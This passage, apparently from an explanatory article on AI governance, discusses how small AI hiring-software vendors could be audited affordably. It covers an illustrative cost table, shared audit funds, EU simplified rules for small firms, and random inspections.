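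In the United States, six of the largest AI and technology companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, Reuters reported that month. Their commitments do not cover a 60-person vendor, and New York's audit requirement applies to employers.

The remaining option is for customers to test the gap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* reports that investors require evidence of assurance, insurers consider it in coverage decisions, and purchasing teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual duty. techUK is a trade body with a role in the British consortium, so it has an interest in demand for audits. A vendor can answer a questionnaire from a policy that nobody follows, as happened at DeepDelver's company, so a buyer would learn more from the hosting company's list of the last ten releases and the matching reviews.

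### What could a small firm afford?

The examiner's work for the supermarket might take about 60 hours. The table uses invented figures because prices for this kind of check are hard to find.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agree on the claims and compare the inventories | 12 |
| Match 20 releases with their reviews and rerun three tests | 16 |
| Read 59 human checks at ten minutes each | 10 |
| Look for unreported incidents | 8 |
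| Interview four people and write the report | 14 |

At €150 an hour, this comes to €9,000, or 0.15% of yearly costs for a firm that spends €6 million a year. The firm's staff would also spend time finding records, and much more time if they had to start keeping them. Jarvers's start-up needed 32 hours just to install its logging system.

A vendor that pays the whole bill may expect to choose the examiner, an arrangement that went badly in Gujarat's pollution audits. If 30 customers shared the cost, each would pay €300 and they could choose the examiner together. An insurer could do the same for the vendors it covers. The British government has an £11 million fund for AI assurance, but it is meant to support the development of new methods, not routine checks. Nobody seems to have tried a shared fund for auditing small AI vendors.

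The best argument for lighter rules is that a check costs nearly the same however small the firm is. For a six-person vendor with costs of €600,000, the same examination would make up 1.5% of the total. The EU has accepted part of this argument. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 allows simpler technical documentation and lets small and mid-sized firms without partner or linked companies meet some quality-management requirements in a simpler way. Under the general rule, a provider's quality system should be proportionate to its size but must not give people weaker protection.

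That condition matters because a vendor's headcount is a poor measure of how many people its software affects. If the invented firm has 100 customers and each receives 2,000 applications a year, its 60 employees influence the prospects of up to 200,000 applicants, while a manufacturer with 6,000 employees might use AI only to plan its deliveries. It makes sense to reduce a small vendor's paperwork, especially documents that repeat its release log and test files. But cutting the outside checks because the vendor is small would leave those applicants with less protection than people who apply through a larger vendor's software.

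Random inspections would cost less than examining every vendor each year. If a regulator examined one in ten each year, the average cost would be €900 per vendor per year, and each vendor would have a 41% chance of at least one inspection in five years. Many defense suppliers corrected their security scores once inspections became likely, so the same prospect might improve AI vendors' records too. But a vendor that expects no penalty for missing review records has little reason to keep honest ones before an inspection.
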